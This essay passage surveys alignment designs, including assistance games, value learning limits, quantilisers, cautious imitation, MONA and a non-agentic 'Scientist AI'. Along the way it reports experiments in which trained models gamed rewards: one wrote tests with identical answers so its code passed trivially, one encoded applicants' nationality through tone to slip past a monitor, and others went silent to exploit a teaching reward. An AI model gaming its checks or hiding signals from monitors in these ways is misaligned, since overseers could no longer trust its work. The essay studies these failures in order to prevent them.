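*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats value learning as a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. Another of Dewey's premises, that what people want is only a means to the agent's reward, therefore fails.

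Uncertainty can also make the robot willing to let people stop it. Suppose the robot is considering a dam that people would value at either +10 or −20. It can build the dam at once, or propose it and let a person decide. A rejected plan is worth 0.

| Robot's confidence that people want the dam | Person decides correctly | Value of building at once | Value of letting the person decide |
|---|---|---|---|
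| 60% | Always | −2 | 6 |
| 90% | Always | 7 | 9 |
| 60% | 80% of the time | −2 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 80% of the time | 7 | 6.8 |

In the last row, the robot does better by its own estimate if it goes ahead without asking. That is fine if its 90% confidence is justified. But if the designers left what people really want out of the possibilities they gave the robot, it can become confident of something false, and then it will stop deferring when people most need it to. Waiting for people also slows the robot down, and the protection weakens as the robot learns more and people's judgement looks less reliable by comparison.

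The robot also has to interpret people correctly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the right inference from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. If someone always takes the nearest cup, the robot can't infer from their choice which colour they like. People may also change how they act because they know the robot is learning from them.

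### What counts as evidence about values?

A value learner can learn a lot from data, but it can't learn how the data relate to people's values, because it never observes those values directly. Everitt and colleagues conclude that designers must specify this relation themselves. A natural choice is to assume that people act more or less rationally to get what they want, but this assumption fails if the agent has drugged or threatened them.

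*Embedded Agency* imagines an agent that drugs people to make them easier to satisfy. *value learners and wireheading* proposes testing for such faults by asking whether the agent would expect to gain from pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains. An agent that passes this test might still interrogate people by force to learn their values as accurately as possible.

The problem would remain even if the agent never interfered with anyone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants. They model a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

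Suppose Ben bets on roulette every Friday and usually loses:

| What Ben wants | How he chooses his actions |
|---|---|
| To be richer | He overestimates his chances |
| To be poorer | He has the same bias, but always works against his own goal |
| To do exactly what he does | Perfectly, one step at a time |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |

All four descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching Ben for longer doesn't help. Simplicity doesn't single out the realistic account either, because that account has to describe all his biases, whereas the last two need only a description of his behaviour and a few extra lines of code. The account in which he wants to be poorer is the realistic one with two signs reversed, so it is hardly more complicated. The result about simplicity is only partly formal because, as with AIXI, it depends on the choice of programming language.

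Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason. They note that people often agree on when someone is being irrational, so people must already share such assumptions. Language models have presumably absorbed many of them from human writing and would guess that Ben wants money and misjudges the odds. This makes value learning look more practical than the theorem alone suggests. But an agent that relied on a language model's guesses would inherit the model's mistakes, much as an agent graded by a language model would.

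### Choosing from the best one per cent

The other family of designs accepts that the goal will be wrong and limits what the agent can do with it. Marklund and colleagues proved that some limited amount of optimisation beats none, but their theorem doesn't give the amount. The quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, comes with a definite guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. (MIRI is the later name of the Singularity Institute.)

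A quantiliser starts from the actions that a trusted policy might take, for example those of a careful person, each with its probability. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top *q*. With *q* = 1%, an action in the top group becomes 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted policy, and every other action becomes impossible. No action's probability rises more than 100-fold, so the expected harm can't rise more than 100-fold either:

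$$\sum_a Q(a)\,H(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,H(a)$$

*D*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* under the trusted policy, *Q*(*a*) is its probability under the quantiliser, and *H*(*a*) is the harm it does. Suppose the trusted policy has a 1 in 10 million chance of a disaster that costs 1,000,000 points, and the faulty utility function ranks the disaster above everything else:

| Agent | Chance of disaster | Expected harm |
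|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
| Picks from the top 10% | 1 in 1 million | 1 |
| Picks from the top 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Picks from the top 0.001% | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| Maximiser | Certain | 1,000,000 |

The bound holds even if no one knows which actions are disastrous. It undermines the premise that the agent will go against its designers' wishes once doing so brings more reward. A quantiliser will hardly ever try to seize control if careful people hardly ever do. MIRI adds that a quantiliser also would not build a maximiser to do its work, provided the trusted policy makes this sufficiently unlikely.

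This design gives up exceptionally good plans, because finding them reliably would loosen its bound on harm. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, the agent would have to pick from the top billionth to find one reliably, and the bound on its expected harm would then be a billion times the trusted policy's expected harm.

Quantilisers also give weaker protection over many steps. Suppose a disaster takes three unusual actions in a row, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance under the trusted policy. The chance of all three is 1 in a billion. An agent that picks from the top 1% at each step can raise the chance of each action to 1 in 10. The chance of all three is then 1 in 1,000, a million times higher than before. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps limits the increase to a factor of 100, but then the agent can only expect to do about as well as the top 1% of human plans.

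The essay *when to use quantilization* adds that the guarantee is about hidden harm. Some of a trusted person's actions may also have rare, enormous hidden benefits, and a quantiliser might leave those actions out. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

### Staying close to an imitation

Developers already use a penalty in RLHF to keep language models close to their starting point. But that starting point is a model that predicts what people would do, and its predictions can be wrong. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why such errors matter. Suppose a trusted person would never take some action, but the model imitating them gives it a 1% chance. An agent that takes the action 1% of the time matches the model exactly, yet by the usual measure of distance it is infinitely far from the person.

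"RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proves that a very careful imitation is especially easy to exploit in new situations. Like AIXI, the imitation it studies considers every computable explanation and gives more weight to short ones. Suppose that "act like this person until it first snows in June, then maximise reward" takes 30 bits more to write down than "act like this person". Until it snows in June, both fit the data equally well, so the imitation has to give the longer explanation at least about a billionth of the weight of the shorter one. An RL agent can act like the person until it snows in June and then switch to maximising reward. The switch adds only about 30 bits in total to the agent's distance from the imitation, however long the agent goes on maximising reward.

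More training data helps very little. With more data, the simplest event that has never happened before becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. A designer would have to set an extremely tight limit on distance, and the limit would have to cover the agent's whole life, since 30 bits spread over a million steps is hardly noticeable.

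Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent that started from Mixtral played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive a simulated student's replies were. The agent could depart from Mixtral's behavior only up to a set limit over the whole conversation. The tighter limit allowed a pattern that Mixtral would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. The agents tended to stop speaking, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a looser limit, they also removed blank lines to fit more empty replies into each conversation. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better than that of the tightly limited agents 85% of the time, and better than that of the loosely limited agents 89% of the time.

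The experiment shows that a limit that sounds tight can allow very unhuman behaviour if the behaviour is simple. However, the silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and the theorem is about an ideal imitation that nobody can run. The experiment also didn't test the argument's assumption that policies that earn the most reward are usually simple. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that the effect of errors in the reward grows exponentially as developers weaken the drift penalty. Under the standard formula, if an answer scores 2 points too high, a penalty weight of 1 makes it about 7 times too likely compared with an accurately scored answer, and a weight of 0.2 makes it about 22,000 times too likely.

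### Caution about the unfamiliar

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an imitation that assumes the worst. It keeps several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The probabilities then add up to less than 100%, and it asks for help the rest of the time. Suppose it is driving on an icy road beside a frozen lake:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Cautious imitation |
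|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 60% | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| Steer round the ice | 30% | 25% | 35% | 25% |
| Drive onto the lake | 10% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask for help | | | | 15% |

If one of the models is correct, the cautious imitation never gives an action a higher probability than the real person does. An agent that stays close to the imitation is then at least as restricted as one that stays close to the person. If the person would never seize control of the reward, the agent won't either, however much it would gain.

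The agent needs people on call, though its requests for help become rarer over time. It also can't do anything radically unlike what people do. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman performance" rather than the best possible. They could not test the design because nobody knows how to compute such an imitation for a large language model.

Researchers have tried simpler kinds of caution when a language model writes many answers and a reward model picks one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts points from answers unlike the language model's usual ones, because the reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar answers. This works if unfamiliar answers get a large penalty and ordinary answers get a small one, but a brilliant, unusual answer would lose points too.

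*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) adds random noise to the scores instead. If the reward model's errors follow a bell curve, the noise limits how much the model overrates the chosen answer on average, however many answers there are to choose from. More noise lowers that limit, but also makes the chosen answer less likely to outscore an ordinary one. By the paper's formulas, if the errors have a standard deviation of 1, noise of size 2 limits the average overrating to 0.5 points and the chance of outscoring an ordinary answer to 64%. With noise of size 0.5, the limits are 2 points and 92%.

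### Short horizons and human foresight

An agent that cares only about its next action has no reason to prepare a takeover, but it is also useless for long projects. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, let people supply the foresight. At each step, the agent gets its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\,\big[\,r_{\text{now}}(s_t,a)+r_{\text{approval}}(s_t,a)\,\big]$$

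Ordinary RL would also add the rewards that actually arrive later. Leaving them out removes the agent's incentive to set up a future exploit, even one that nobody could detect.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in programming tasks where a model first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, not on how thorough they were. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made the code trivial. The model trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on hidden tests.

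In a second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided each one from the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more harshly than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality missed this. MONA models scored about as well as a model could without knowing the nationality.

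The overseer must base approval on expectations, without looking at results. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced this approval with the outcome of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the loan decision, the smuggling came back. The requirement excludes much of the feedback from consequences that Silver and Sutton want their agents to learn from. A MONA agent could hardly have learned AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems, where they think the danger is still small enough for developers to find and fix exploits.

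MONA weakens the premise that an agent eventually gets more reward by going against its designers' wishes, because that reward would come too late to count. It doesn't stop exploits that need only one step, such as code that recognises the tests or an argument that misleads the overseer. Designers must therefore keep each step too small to do serious harm, which gets harder as agents become more capable. MONA also doesn't remove goals that a model has acquired elsewhere, such as in pretraining.

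### Predicting without acting

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that is not an agent. One part would produce theories to explain what people have observed, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its training would reward accurate explanations and predictions, not effects on the world. When several theories fit the data, it would consider all of them and give a less certain answer.

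The Scientist AI proposal challenges the premise that designers who want a very capable machine would build an agent like Dewey's. A Scientist AI could help researchers understand a disease or choose an experiment, but people or other machines would have to carry out the work. It could also check an agent's proposed actions. For example, if an agent running an electricity grid proposed relaxing a safety limit, the Scientist AI could estimate the chance of a serious blackout, and a simple program could block the change if that chance was above 0.1%. To be useful as a check, the Scientist AI would have to understand the agent's plans well enough to recognise dangerous ones, including those the agent had designed to look harmless.

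The proposal gives up autonomous action, which is much of what customers pay for. A developer could easily restore it by repeatedly asking the system which action is most likely to make the most money and carrying out the answer. This would bring back the search for the best action and the problems of a badly chosen goal, even if the system answering the questions had no goals.
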